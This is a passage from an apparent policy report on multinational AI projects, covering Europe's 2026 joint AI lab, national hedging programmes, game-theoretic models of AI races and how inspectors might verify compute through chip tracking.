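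Owning shares would not necessarily bring control. In Bostrom's example, one class of share carries one vote and another carries 1,000. If the public held a million single-vote shares and the founders held 10,000 of the others, the founders would own about 1% of the shares and cast 91% of the votes. He suggests that the United States could offer the shares with more votes to countries that cooperated with it on AI rules or export controls.

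This model would let governments run national programmes without breaking an agreement, so they would have no violation to hide. Bostrom expects rivals such as China to keep their programmes even if they owned a lot of American shares and trusted the United States to respect their property. He hopes that a share of the profits would make them hurry a little less. He also points out that Intelsat and a joint laboratory would each need a separate ban to prevent rival projects, and that his model could include one too.

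Shares insure a country against missing the profits from AGI but not against losing access to it. If the United States stopped exporting its best models, a foreign country with shares might still collect dividends, but its armed forces and companies would have to use weaker systems. A government worried about that would want its own laboratory, however many shares it held.

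## Europe's joint AI lab of 2026 and the efforts beside it

Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland kept all their other AI efforts when they launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission in December 2026. The lab starts with a little over €1 billion, about a tenth of the public money on offer for the AI gigafactories, a group of very large European data centres. Its members also support Mistral and other companies separately. The lab is closer to insurance than these efforts are, in case today's AI methods stop improving or the United States restricts access to American models. Few of the other efforts look like insurance against the lab's failure.

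### From a Franco-German plan to seven members

France, Germany and the Commission announced a European Frontier AI initiative in November 2025. EFAI almost certainly grew out of it, since the initiative also planned a non-profit lab with public and private funding and had the same three sponsors. According to the journalist Luca Bertuzzi's *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* (2026), the sponsors meant to launch it in late March 2026. In February they had still not settled its funding, location or leadership, according to his *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (2026).

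On 17 July the Franco-German Ministerial Council (2026) was still working out which legal entities would carry out the project, and it expected a third state to join by the end of the summer. France and Germany probably needed one, because the legal form they chose, a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), requires at least three member states. An EDIC is a legal person that states set up together to run a digital project, under Commission-approved statutes. The launch came eight months late but with seven members. The lab should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

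The founders want EFAI to do research that is, in the Élysée's words, "too long-term for private venture capital alone" but needs more computing power and engineering than universities have. They want it to go beyond large language models, practise open science, keep leading researchers in Europe and lead to new companies. The February plans included AI agents, robotics and "world models", which learn to predict how their surroundings will change.

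The founders do not appear to have adopted an exclusivity rule. They plan to keep supporting existing companies, and several announced other AI projects the same week. The EDIC's statutes could still oblige members to supply money or computing time, but a ban on outside work would contradict nearly everything else these governments are doing. France needed a defence exemption from Euratom but seems to need none from EFAI, so it has no reason to hide a national programme from its partners.

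### What the members pool

Companies are providing most of the cash. The founding private partners have promised €800 million over five years. They include Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns the Lidl supermarkets, and AMD, an American chip designer. The governments plan to contribute mainly time on public computers, amounting to 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years. A GPU-hour is one hour of use of a GPU, the type of chip used for most AI work.

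An allocation of 100 million GPU-hours a year equals about 11,400 chips running continuously. An H100-class chip at 40% utilisation does about 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so the lab would get about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP a year. That is enough to train seven models the size of Mistral Large 2, but less than a third of the compute used to train Grok 4 in 2025. A run of 10^27 FLOP would use seven years of the allocation.

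These figures depend on the type of chip, which the governments have not specified. With Rubin chips at 16-bit precision, the same number of hours would give four times as much computing. But Europe's public supercomputers stand in several countries and have other users, so the lab could rarely use its whole allocation for one training run.

The computing time may be worth as much as the cash. At an assumed price of €2 per GPU-hour, it comes to €200 million a year, or €1 billion over five years. But the members are keeping their computers, so if Germany quarrelled with its partners, it could immediately use the same chips for German projects.

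### The gigafactories

EuroHPC, the body through which the EU and its member states buy supercomputers, invited bids for the AI gigafactories on 30 July 2026. The Commission plans on about 100,000 advanced chips in each. According to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), consortia will build and run the gigafactories, and EuroHPC and several states will jointly buy computing time from them.

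Eighteen states have signed the purchasing agreement, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*. They include all of EFAI's seven founders except Luxembourg and the Netherlands. The agreement allows for up to seven gigafactories. W.Media's *EU planning seven AI gigafactories with €30 billion investment* (2026) reports up to €10 billion in public money and an expected €20 billion or more in private investment. Bids were due by 12 November, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *EU opens AI Gigafactories call to spur over EUR 30 billion*.

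Each gigafactory in the first group of up to four can receive as much as €500 million from the EU in two phases, and the participating states must match that amount. One gigafactory could therefore receive about €1 billion of public money, roughly as much as EFAI's entire starting fund.

It would also have far more computing power. A plant with 100,000 chips running all year provides 876 million GPU-hours, almost nine times the lab's allocation, or about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP with H100-class chips. In a hundred days, those chips could do 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is less than training Grok 4 took. The same number of Rubin chips could do 1.4 × 10^27 in that time. But a single developer is unlikely to get a whole plant for that long, because the operators will have other customers.

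The purchase of computing time is joint, but governments care which country hosts each plant. France offered to host one as soon as the call opened. Agence Europe reported that France would order €100 million of computing capacity from a plant on French soil for its public administrations, including research and hospitals. At €2 per GPU-hour, that would buy 50 million hours, half of what the seven EFAI members together plan to give the lab in a year. Civil needs are enough to explain the order, but the plant would also give France spare capacity for a national programme.

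### Mistral, its partners and the national agencies

Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens formed an alliance at the Paris summit where the governments launched the lab. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*, Mistral and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, will develop computing capacity for advanced models. Mistral will also work with BMW and Siemens on models for designing and testing vehicles. The French presidency estimated that the eight companies' projects could add up to €150 billion a year to Europe's GDP by 2030–2035. Another 80 companies presented about 30 projects worth more than €3 billion in total.

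France and Germany also cooperate outside EFAI. Germany's digital ministry, the BMDS, describes a partnership in which Mistral and SAP build AI agents for civil servants, overseen by a board that ministers from both countries chair. The national research institutes DFKI in Germany and Inria in France have founded a joint centre, which DFKI's *Milestone for Europe's digital sovereignty* presents as a move beyond "mere declarations of intent". The two governments have also promised to advance an industrial AI project, intended for industries including carmaking, under EU rules that let states subsidise their own companies for a shared European purpose.

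Some programmes are more clearly national. In May 2026 Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation, SPRIND, started Next Frontier AI, a €125 million programme to help create frontier labs in Europe. Jano Costard, who runs SPRIND's competitions, said global competition was moving too fast to wait for others to enter the market, according to TechCentral.ie's *Germany allocates €125m to pan-European AI lab effort* (2026). France has taken the supercomputer maker Bull back into state ownership. Bull's first major contract since then was for a joint European supercomputer, Lumi-AI, as Kelly (2026) reported in *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*.

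| Effort | Who is behind it | Money | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EFAI** | Seven states, the Commission and companies | Over €1 billion to start, plus public computing time | Long-term research |
| **Gigafactories** | The EU, 18 states and private consortia | Up to €10 billion public, at least €20 billion private | Computing power |
| **Projects presented in Paris** | 80 companies | Over €3 billion | Speeding up AI development in Europe |
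| **Lumi-AI** | EuroHPC | €387 million | A public AI supercomputer |
| **Next Frontier AI** | Germany | €125 million | New frontier labs |

Most of these efforts involve more than one country. European governments are choosing different partners for different purposes, and EFAI is one of several such groups.

### Which effort is the insurance?

The gigafactories complement the lab rather than insure against its failure, because a successful lab would need more computing time. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, also treats the two as complements in its *Frontier AI initiative*, where the gigafactories supply the computing power and the lab does the research.

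Mistral isn't a hedge against EFAI either. It was training large models years before the lab existed, and European governments would want a company that sells such models even if the lab did very well. Mistral could also use the lab's published methods. Mistral and the gigafactories are Europe's main bet, and they depend on roughly the same approach to AI as the American leaders. EFAI is a smaller bet that a different approach will be needed.

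SPRIND's programme comes closest to a hedge. It pays for new frontier labs, which could end up doing much the same work as EFAI, and Germany started it when the joint lab was already two months late. But its declared purpose was to reduce dependence on the United States and China, and €125 million is a small sum for frontier AI.

Governments risk little by joining EFAI because their larger investments are elsewhere, but for the same reason they may neglect it. Euratom's Orgel reactor also avoided competing with national industries and ended up without customers. EFAI's sponsors have a better plan for using the results. They want the lab to start companies and hand them over when "private capital can take over", as their 2025 announcement, quoted by CFG, puts it. Governments that care where those companies are based may then revive the old demand for a fair return.

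National programmes are likely to take on the secret work that the lab's openness rules out. CFG had wanted the lab to do security-sensitive work under careful oversight, including research with both civil and military uses, but the founders have instead emphasised open science. Members have less reason to fear exclusion from an open lab, since anyone can read its results. But a defence ministry that wants a secret system will have to go elsewhere, most obviously to a domestic company it trusts. If serious hedges develop beside EFAI, they will probably start with such arrangements.

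### The June cut-off

Europe's larger fear is losing access to American AI, which happened briefly in June 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The models returned on 1 July. ABP Live's *Germany, France Join Forces To Build European AI Powerhouse* (2026) describes an order, evidently the same one, to deny foreign users access to a company's best AI on national security grounds.

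The 19-day interruption probably did little lasting harm, but it showed how quickly a government can cut off a model that runs in its companies' data centres. When the wartime atomic partnership ended, Britain kept its scientists' know-how, whereas a customer who uses a model over the internet has no copy of it. Lawfare argues that the United States now has a licensing system for AI models in practice. If so, European customers depend on decisions in which their governments have no vote.

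At the Paris summit, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year. She argued that Europe should therefore invest where "the risks of dependency are the greatest". The Commission is also preparing an equity fund that could buy stakes in AI and semiconductor companies.

France, Germany and the Commission had announced the joint lab seven months before the June order, so the order cannot have prompted it. The order may have helped to attract members, since the initiative grew from two states in mid-July to seven by December. The need for a third state and the chance to share in the lab's results could also explain this growth.

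EFAI would be of little use if a second cut-off came soon, because it has not begun work and plans to do research rather than run a service for millions of users. Mistral could offer weaker models at once, and the gigafactories, once built, could run them on a large scale. Together they would give Europe decent insurance against a temporary loss of American models.

Europe is less well insured against losing American chips. A data centre would keep the chips it had already bought but could not easily replace or add to them. AMD, one of the lab's founding partners, is subject to American export controls. BMW, Siemens, Airbus and ASML have promised large centres for designing AI chips, but these chips are for cars, aircraft and robots. Europe's best protection is probably ASML, because the United States needs ASML's machines and each side could therefore hurt the other.

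### Must mid-sized powers pool?

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's blueprint for multinational AI development makes a general case for projects like EFAI by arguing that mid-sized powers must pool their resources to compete in advanced AI. EFAI's founders agree, at least officially, saying that no European country or company could assemble the necessary money, computing power and talent alone.

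The cost of training supports the argument. CFG says the cost of developing frontier models grows 3.5-fold each year, and cites Epoch AI's estimate that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train them. If a frontier model costs €1 billion in 2027 and that growth continues, one will cost about €12 billion in 2029. Germany's €125 million would cover an eighth of the 2027 cost and about a hundredth of the 2029 cost.

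The same figures make EFAI look too small. Its starting fund would pay for one frontier model in 2027, with almost nothing left for salaries or failed experiments. Its computing time falls further short. If the largest runs have grown fivefold a year since Grok 4, they will reach about 1.25 × 10^28 FLOP by the middle of 2027, when the lab should be opening. A full year of its public computing time would provide about 1% of that with H100-class chips and 5% with Rubins.

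EFAI's founders could answer that they do not intend to match the largest companies. A new method might need far less computing power, and a lab without products to sell can try ideas that those companies neglect. This is a reasonable case for funding research, but a weaker one for expecting Europe to compete at the frontier. Agents and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, are also among the most active research areas at the American labs, which can test each idea on a far larger scale.

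European governments could pool enough to get much closer. A single gigafactory with Rubin chips, running for the joint lab all year, would do about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, or two-fifths of the projected run. No European government has proposed this. They have pooled most readily where each can keep something at home, such as a data centre or a grant to its own companies, and have put much less into the lab, where they would have to share control of the research. CFG had hoped for British, Canadian and Swiss partners, but all seven founding states belong to the EU.

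So far, Europe's experience supports the blueprint's claim that a mid-sized country cannot reach the frontier alone, but it gives little reason to think that governments that accept this will pool enough resources. They have another chance to do so in the talks on the EU's budget for 2028–2034. *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution*, The54's open letter of October 2026 from a group of entrepreneurs and scientists, warned that whatever this budget leaves out "will not exist before 2035". That is too strong, since states can fund a joint lab directly, as EFAI's members plan to do with computing time. But when the money comes from national budgets, each government can more easily spend it at home instead.

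## What the cases share, and when one national programme leads to another

Members of joint projects have often kept national programmes, but their partners rarely responded by starting new ones. Euratom appears twice in the table below because France's bomb and the members' civil programmes affected it differently.

| Case | Was there a hedge? | Was it declared? | What it insured against | What the joint effort lost | Did others respond? |
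|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **France's bomb and Euratom, 1955–60** | Yes | In principle, though France hid much of the work | Dependence on allies for nuclear arms | Inspection of military work | West Germany demanded equal inspection |
| **Civil programmes in Euratom, 1958–69** | Partly, but they were also ordinary industrial policy | Yes | Dependence on partners and on the United States | Money, researchers and customers for its reactors | Smaller members demanded a fair return |
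| **Britain and the atomic partnership, 1943–58** | No, Britain built its own bomb after the cut-off | The later programme was | Nothing until it was too late | Nothing | Britain's reactor plans made the Americans more reluctant to share |
| **American bombs and the 1946 plan** | Yes | Yes | Failure of the talks | Probably some Soviet trust | The Soviet programme had already begun |
| **The Soviet bomb and the 1946 plan** | Doubtful | No | The American monopoly | Probably little | The United States was already making bombs |
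| **Soviet biological weapons, 1971–92** | Doubtful | No | Perhaps American cheating | Nothing, as there was no pool | The United States did not restart its programme |
| **Symphonie and Intelsat, from 1967** | Yes | Yes | A minor role in the global system | Little | The United States put conditions on rocket launches |
| **Europe's joint AI lab, 2026** | Few of the other efforts are hedges | Yes | Mainly the loss of American AI | Too early to tell | Too early to tell |

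### What recurs and what does not

Governments kept most of these programmes openly, and partners who objected usually asked for inspections or contracts rather than starting a matching programme. The closest example of one partner's insurance programme prompting another's was Western Europe's split into two uranium enrichment groups, but the lack of a joint plant explains that split better than fear of a partner's programme does.

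Most of the national programmes were also at least as old as the joint project, so governments had to decide whether to close laboratories that already had staff, budgets and political supporters. Only Britain closed its laboratories, and it had little choice in wartime.

The damage varied much more. Euratom's members could easily build or buy other reactors, while Intelsat's customers had no alternative for years. A joint AI project would probably start out closer to Euratom, because its members can already buy good models from companies.

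Both of the fully covert programmes were Soviet, and neither ran beside a body that pooled money, staff or results, so none of these cases involves a member of a working joint project hiding an entire programme from its partners. It may be that no state has done this, or that any state that did has not been found out.

A handful of chosen cases cannot show how often members hedge. The same few states recur, so the cases are not independent. Historians also write more about ventures that led to quarrels than about ones that ran smoothly, and they cannot write about programmes that stayed secret.

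### When insurance pays: a model with invented numbers

A simple model helps explain why one national programme sometimes leads to another and sometimes does not. Its numbers are invented, and its units are arbitrary.

Suppose that a member loses 500 if the joint project fails it and it has no national programme, but only 200 if it has one. The programme costs 20. It also takes staff and chips away from the joint project, which costs each member another 10. The owner thus pays 30 in every case to save 300 if things go wrong. If *p* is the chance of failure, the programme pays when

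*p* × (500 − 200) > 20 + 10, or *p* > 10%.

At a 5% chance of failure, a member without a programme expects to lose 25, and one with a programme expects to lose 40. With two members in this position, neither would start a programme for insurance alone. But suppose one starts a programme anyway, perhaps because its armed forces insist. Its partner takes this as a sign of trouble and raises its estimate of the chance of failure from 5% to 15%, which is above the threshold, so it starts a programme too. The first member then raises its estimate in the same way and has a reason to continue.

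The table gives one member's expected loss in each situation, using the 5% estimate when the partner has no programme and the 15% estimate when it has one. It also includes the 10 that the member loses if the partner has a programme.

| | Partner has no programme | Partner has a programme |
|---|---|---|
| **Member has no programme** | 25 | 85 |
| **Member has a programme** | 40 | 70 |

Both members do best if neither has a programme. But once its partner has one, a member faces a loss of 70 with its own programme and 85 without, so neither will want to be the only one to stop. This is true even if the partner's programme was harmless and the real chance of failure never changed. In that case, a misunderstanding doubles each member's true expected loss from 25 to 50.

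Whether one national programme leads to others therefore depends heavily on how much members infer from each other's programmes. Suppose a project has seven members, and each programme they can see adds three percentage points to their estimates. One programme raises the estimate from 5% to 8%, and no other member starts its own. A second raises it to 11%, and all the remaining members do. Such a project could tolerate one known national programme but not two. This may be part of why France's bomb did not lead to a second bomb programme inside Euratom, though West Germany's promise not to build one is a simpler explanation.

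The model also shows why members might hedge too much. A programme's owner counts its own loss of 10 from a weaker joint project but ignores the same loss to each of the other members. With five members, the group loses 70 from each programme. If a programme benefits only its owner, it is worthwhile for the group only when the joint project's chance of failure exceeds 23%. Between 10% and 23%, a member gains by hedging, but the others together lose more than it gains.

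Early warning can reverse the process. Suppose members learned of trouble early enough to prepare, for example through inspections, and this cut the loss without a programme from 500 to 300. A programme, which limits the loss to 200, would then save only 100, and the threshold would rise to 30%. Even members who put the risk at 15% could close their programmes, and their estimates might then fall back to 5%. If the warning also cut the loss for members with programmes from 200 to 150, the threshold would be 20%, still above the 15% estimate.

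Early warning would not address every motive for a national programme. France wanted nuclear weapons in service, and warning about Euratom's troubles would not have met that aim.

### The stag hunt and the security dilemma

The losses in the table follow the pattern of the stag hunt, a story political scientists take from Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a rabbit. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, ranks the outcomes for each hunter. The best is sharing the stag, the second is catching a rabbit while the others wait, the third is everyone chasing rabbits, and the worst is waiting while someone else leaves. A hunter who prefers the stag may still chase a rabbit because he fears that another hunter will.

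Reassurance can solve a stag hunt, since nobody wants to cheat a partner who is sure to cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does best by cheating while the other cooperates, so a reassured player would still cheat if the game were played only once.

Jervis gives an example of how planners can overlook the best outcome. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered whether to build a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. It never mentioned the possibility that neither would. A defence ministry that assumes its partners will hedge makes the same mistake, because it never considers the outcome with a loss of 25.

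The security dilemma is that a state's efforts to protect itself often make other states less safe. It is worst when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Jervis disagrees with the Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga, who thought that whether a weapon was offensive or defensive always depended on "which end of it you are looking at". Jervis points out that fortresses, for example, protect territory but cannot invade a neighbour.

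Chips are more like tanks than fortresses, since they can serve for attack or defence. A programme that deliberately stays a year or so behind the joint project might be closer to a fortress. It would give its owner usable models if it were excluded from the project, but would be a poor starting point for a breakout. Partners would still have to believe that the programme was behind and would stay there.

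Jervis also explains why early warning works. If being cheated would not ruin a state, it can wait to see what others do before it arms. He compares this with a proposed "safety net" for white Rhodesians in the 1970s, which would have guaranteed them fair payment for their property if they left. More of them might have stayed if they had known they could leave later without losing everything. Likewise, a member of a joint AI project might be less tempted to prepare its exit early if it could leave with working models and some chips.

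Researchers disagree about which game fits AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma in which each country values its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Under that assumption, a country that slows down to improve safety always loses ground if the other continues. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) starts from a similar contest but adds deterrence and the benefits of cooperation, including a lower risk that an opponent gains a decisive advantage. Mutual restraint then becomes each side's first choice, which makes the game a stag hunt. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, uses the prisoner's dilemma for capability races and the stag hunt for the adoption of safe practices.

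The disagreement is mostly about what governments want. A member that keeps a programme only as insurance is in a stag hunt, while one that hopes to dominate the others is closer to being in a prisoner's dilemma. Its partners may not know which kind of member it is. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983) argues that both games are usually inadequate models of international conflict, and calls for better models of how states enforce agreements without a higher authority. That criticism applies to the insurance model too, because members in that model cannot bargain, complain or punish each other.

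### Why promises may not be enough

Two members may fail to keep a deal even if they understand each other perfectly. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, calls this a commitment problem. He imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel. But each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and there is no sheriff to stop him. Neither can make his promises believable, and the prospect of future dealings does not help, because the one who is shot cannot retaliate.

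Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traces several kinds of war to large, rapid shifts in power. A weak state that expects to grow stronger can promise to share its later gains, but once it is strong it will want to renegotiate. Its rival knows this and may fight while it still can. In one version of Powell's model, a patient state that is losing power prefers war if

*D* × (1 − *d*) > *d*,

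where *D* is the coming fall in its chance of winning and *d* is the share of the disputed value that war would destroy. If war destroys a fifth, the fall has to exceed 25 percentage points. A state whose chance was about to drop from 50% to 40% would accept a deal, but one facing a drop from 50% to 20% would fight.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to AI and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state gets close to superintelligence. Members of a joint project can respond by building a national programme, which is much less damaging than war. By Powell's reasoning, a smaller expected shift in power should therefore be enough to make them do so. Early warning helps less here, because the danger is that a partner will keep every rule until it is strong enough to ignore them.

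In the earlier cases, members mainly feared one another, but members of a joint AI project might also fear the project's own growing power. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a successful global project might become powerful compared with any one of its members, which would make it an unusual thing for a state to want. If the project had its own models, chips and revenue, members could have a reason to hedge against it even if they trusted every partner.

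### What models of AI races add

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by neglecting safety. In the model, as described in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a team's score is its capability minus its level of safety, and the highest score wins. A team with capability 0.8 and safety 0.6 scores 0.2, so it loses to a less capable team with capability 0.7 and safety 0.3, which scores 0.4.

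Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams and greater enmity between them can raise the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. This supports merging national programmes, since every hedge that develops into a serious competitor adds a team. They also found, to their surprise, that teams take greater risks when they know more about each other, which would count against declaring a hedge. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) qualified this result in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. States compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut back sharply on safety when they discover they are close. On this view, declaring a programme should calm the other members if it is well behind and alarm them if it has nearly caught up.

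In newer models, the players can watch each other and respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. When the risk is low, the firms always race. When it is high, they can keep pace with safety research, and racing regardless of the circumstances is no longer an equilibrium, because at least one firm would gain by changing its strategy alone. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and restraint are possible, and each firm does what it expects the other to do.

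The boundaries depend on how much the firms gain from progress. In one of the paper's examples, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. Of the two patterns, only racing occurs when the disaster rate is below 0.5, and only restraint occurs when it is above 1.

Fudenberg and Koh then hide each firm's newest models from its rival for a fixed time. In the middle range, restraint survives only if the delay is short, because a long delay lets a firm that cheats build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues reach a seemingly contradictory result because the teams in their model choose a safety level once and cannot respond to what they later see. Members of a joint project deal with each other for years, so Fudenberg and Koh's model fits them better. Its players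 are firms, but the two economists think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms are also unsure whether a rival would ever stop. With little trust, they race until disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. Faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is faster still. Members that had already begun to hedge might face the same problem, if each were ready to close its programme only after the others had. A fixed schedule of simultaneous cuts would help more than a slightly better inspection system.

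The speed of detection also affects the temptation to break out. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives continued cooperation a value of 1 and compares it with the expected value of cheating, which depends on the value of winning a race, the chance of catastrophe and the first cheat's chance of winning. Suppose that winning is worth 2, losing and catastrophe are worth nothing, and a race has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the others detect the breach at once and the cheat has a 50% chance of winning a race that avoids catastrophe, cheating is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.8, which is less than cooperating. If slow detection raises the cheat's chance to 80%, cheating is worth 1.28, which is more than cooperating.

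### The case for letting members keep programmes

A ban on national programmes may keep a state from joining at all. In the insurance model, suppose that a wary government puts the risk of failure at 15%. It would lose 65 by staying out, 75 by joining without a programme and 60 by joining with one, so it would join only if it could have a programme. France's position in 1957 was similar. Its partners had to choose between a Euratom that allowed French weapons and one that France would probably reject.

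Members with programmes of their own are also harder to exclude. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that if the United States shut out its allies, a joint project without it might be a credible alternative for them. Moving their resources there would at least slow the American project. The paper calls this very much a second-best option, because the allies would prefer a project led by the United States. Britain's experience suggests that such leverage works slowly if a country starts building it only after being excluded.

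A third benefit is protection against the joint project's mistakes. Forethought fears that an incompetent joint project could lose control of its AI. Scientists in a separate programme might notice an error that everyone in the joint project had missed. But Forethought wants the joint project to have at least a temporary monopoly, so that it can slow down at dangerous moments. It thinks even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable, and competing national programmes would make them harder. The risk of error is therefore a stronger argument for independent teams that test models and study safety than for a second race to the frontier.

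Strong members may benefit from their partners' insurance. Jervis recalls that around 1960 some American analysts thought both sides would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better, because a less vulnerable rival would have less reason to strike first. By the same logic, the United States might want its allies to have enough chips and engineers to feel safe inside a joint project.

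A national programme can also insure a member too well. Jervis thinks cooperation is easiest when a state can survive being cheated but would still lose heavily if the whole arrangement collapsed. A member that loses 200 when the project fails still wants it to succeed, but one that would lose nothing can threaten to leave whenever it wants a concession, much as de Gaulle got his way by threatening to break up the Common Market.

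### What AI changes

An early lead in AI may compound, because a state with better AI can use it to improve the next generation faster. Powell describes a similar danger in disputes over territory. Two states can go on bargaining without war while each concession shifts power only slightly, but the bargaining may break down if the next piece of land is a mountain pass that gives its owner a large military advantage. AI that can do most AI research could give a state a similarly large advantage, and so cause bargaining to break down.

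In the insurance model, a compounding lead raises the loss from having no programme, say from 500 to 1,000. A programme that kept up with the leader and still limited the loss to 200 would then be worthwhile at any risk above about 4%. But a programme that lagged behind might reduce the loss only to 950, so it would not be worthwhile unless the risk exceeded 60%. Governments would be pushed towards either a full-scale programme or none, and the modest, lagging kind that alarms partners least would lose most of its value. Warnings would also have to come much earlier. If leads do not compound, the older cases are a better guide.

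Copying is far easier in AI than it was in atomic energy. British scientists brought home what they had learned at Los Alamos, but Britain still needed years to build reactors. A member that secretly copied a joint project's model weights could run the model as soon as it had enough chips. If such a copy cost its owner only 3 in total and limited the loss to 200, it would be worth having at any risk above 1%. But the copy would soon be out of date, and copying can also hurt a state that breaks out, since others may steal its models and catch up.

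Secrecy may also be easier to suspect than to disprove. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that without early agreements to avoid secrecy, countries may be unable to trust that others have no hidden AI projects. In the insurance model, suspicion is enough to push estimates above the threshold, even if no hidden project exists.

Countries start from unequal positions because some already have major AI companies. The United States has several frontier developers and France has Mistral, while many other governments are paying to develop AI of their own. According to *Searching for European Alternatives* (2026), Britain set up a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million, and two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre announced an open language model in 2025. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates, which has developed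 open models focused on Arabic, and India, whose national programme covers both computing power and model development.

A government whose companies already train frontier models may pay almost nothing extra for insurance. If the cost of 20 disappears, leaving only the harm to the joint project, the government's threshold falls from 10% to about 3%. At a 5% risk, it would therefore keep its programme, while its partners would not start one. Those partners have less reason to be alarmed by a company that existed before the agreement than by a new state laboratory, but they might well react if the government took control of the company or moved its best engineers to military work.

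A small country without such companies might have to pay 200 for a useful programme, which would be worthwhile only if the risk exceeded 70%. It could share the cost with other members in the same position, as France and West Germany did with Symphonie.

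## What inspectors would have to establish

Early warning of a partner's cheating would let members of a joint AI project keep smaller hedges, but inspectors would have to provide it. Verification is the means by which members gain confidence that the others are keeping the rules. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the kinds of claim it could cover, such as the properties of a training run, the safety tests that a developer applied, the uses of a finished model and the amount of computing power. If members kept national programmes beside a joint project, inspectors would have to answer three questions:

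- Does each declared programme stay within its limits?
- Does any member have an undeclared programme?
- Do the joint project's models, methods and staff help national programmes in ways the agreement forbids?

Nuclear inspectors, such as Euratom's, have long experience of checking declared plants. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), they look for secret plants using their own limited information and tips that national intelligence agencies choose to give them. Nuclear practice offers less guidance on leaks from a joint AI project, because uranium, unlike software, cannot be copied.

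### Why permitted programmes are harder to police

Under an exclusivity rule, only the joint project could train frontier models. Any large training run that an inspector found elsewhere would be a violation, just as any uranium mine outside the international authority planned in 1946 would have been. If the agreement instead let members train models with up to 10^27 FLOP, the inspector would have to measure how much compute a run used. Members would also have to agree on how to count the compute in a run that several companies or countries share.

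A government can also use a declared programme to explain away signs of an undeclared one. If a government with no national programme orders 20,000 chips and hires 200 experts in training large models, its partners will ask why, but one with a declared programme can say the chips and staff are for its national laboratory. Permitted vaccine research gave similar cover to Soviet weapons work. Measurement errors can also hide undeclared work. If a declared programme has 100,000 chips and inspectors can account for 95% of their work, the other 5% equals the output of a secret site with 5,000 chips.

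| | Exclusivity rule | Declared programmes allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Declared programmes** | None to measure, but inspectors must check that commercial chips are not training frontier models | Inspectors must measure how much each programme trains |
| **Undeclared programmes** | Any frontier training outside the joint project is a violation | Chip orders and specialist hiring may have a lawful explanation |
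| **Leaks from the joint project** | No national laboratory may train frontier models with the results | A laboratory can present a copied method as its own discovery |

An exclusivity rule would simplify inspection less for AI than it would have for uranium. Members would still need millions of chips to run models for customers, and inspectors would have to check that nobody was training frontier models on them. The rule would also give a government determined to keep its own programme a reason to hide it, whereas inspectors would at least have a list of a declared programme's chips and engineers. A compromise would allow national training only at named sites, where inspectors would measure the work, and would treat a large training run anywhere else as a violation.

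### Counting chips and finding data centres

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the enforcement of AI limits into three tasks: stopping misuse of monitored chips, tracking new chips and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as limits get tighter.

New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced AI processors, three firms supply the fast memory they need, and ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and follow it to a known data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) counts fewer than 20 factories that make cutting-edge AI chips. It favours tracking chips over searching for secret buildings, partly because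 data centres far apart can increasingly train a model together.

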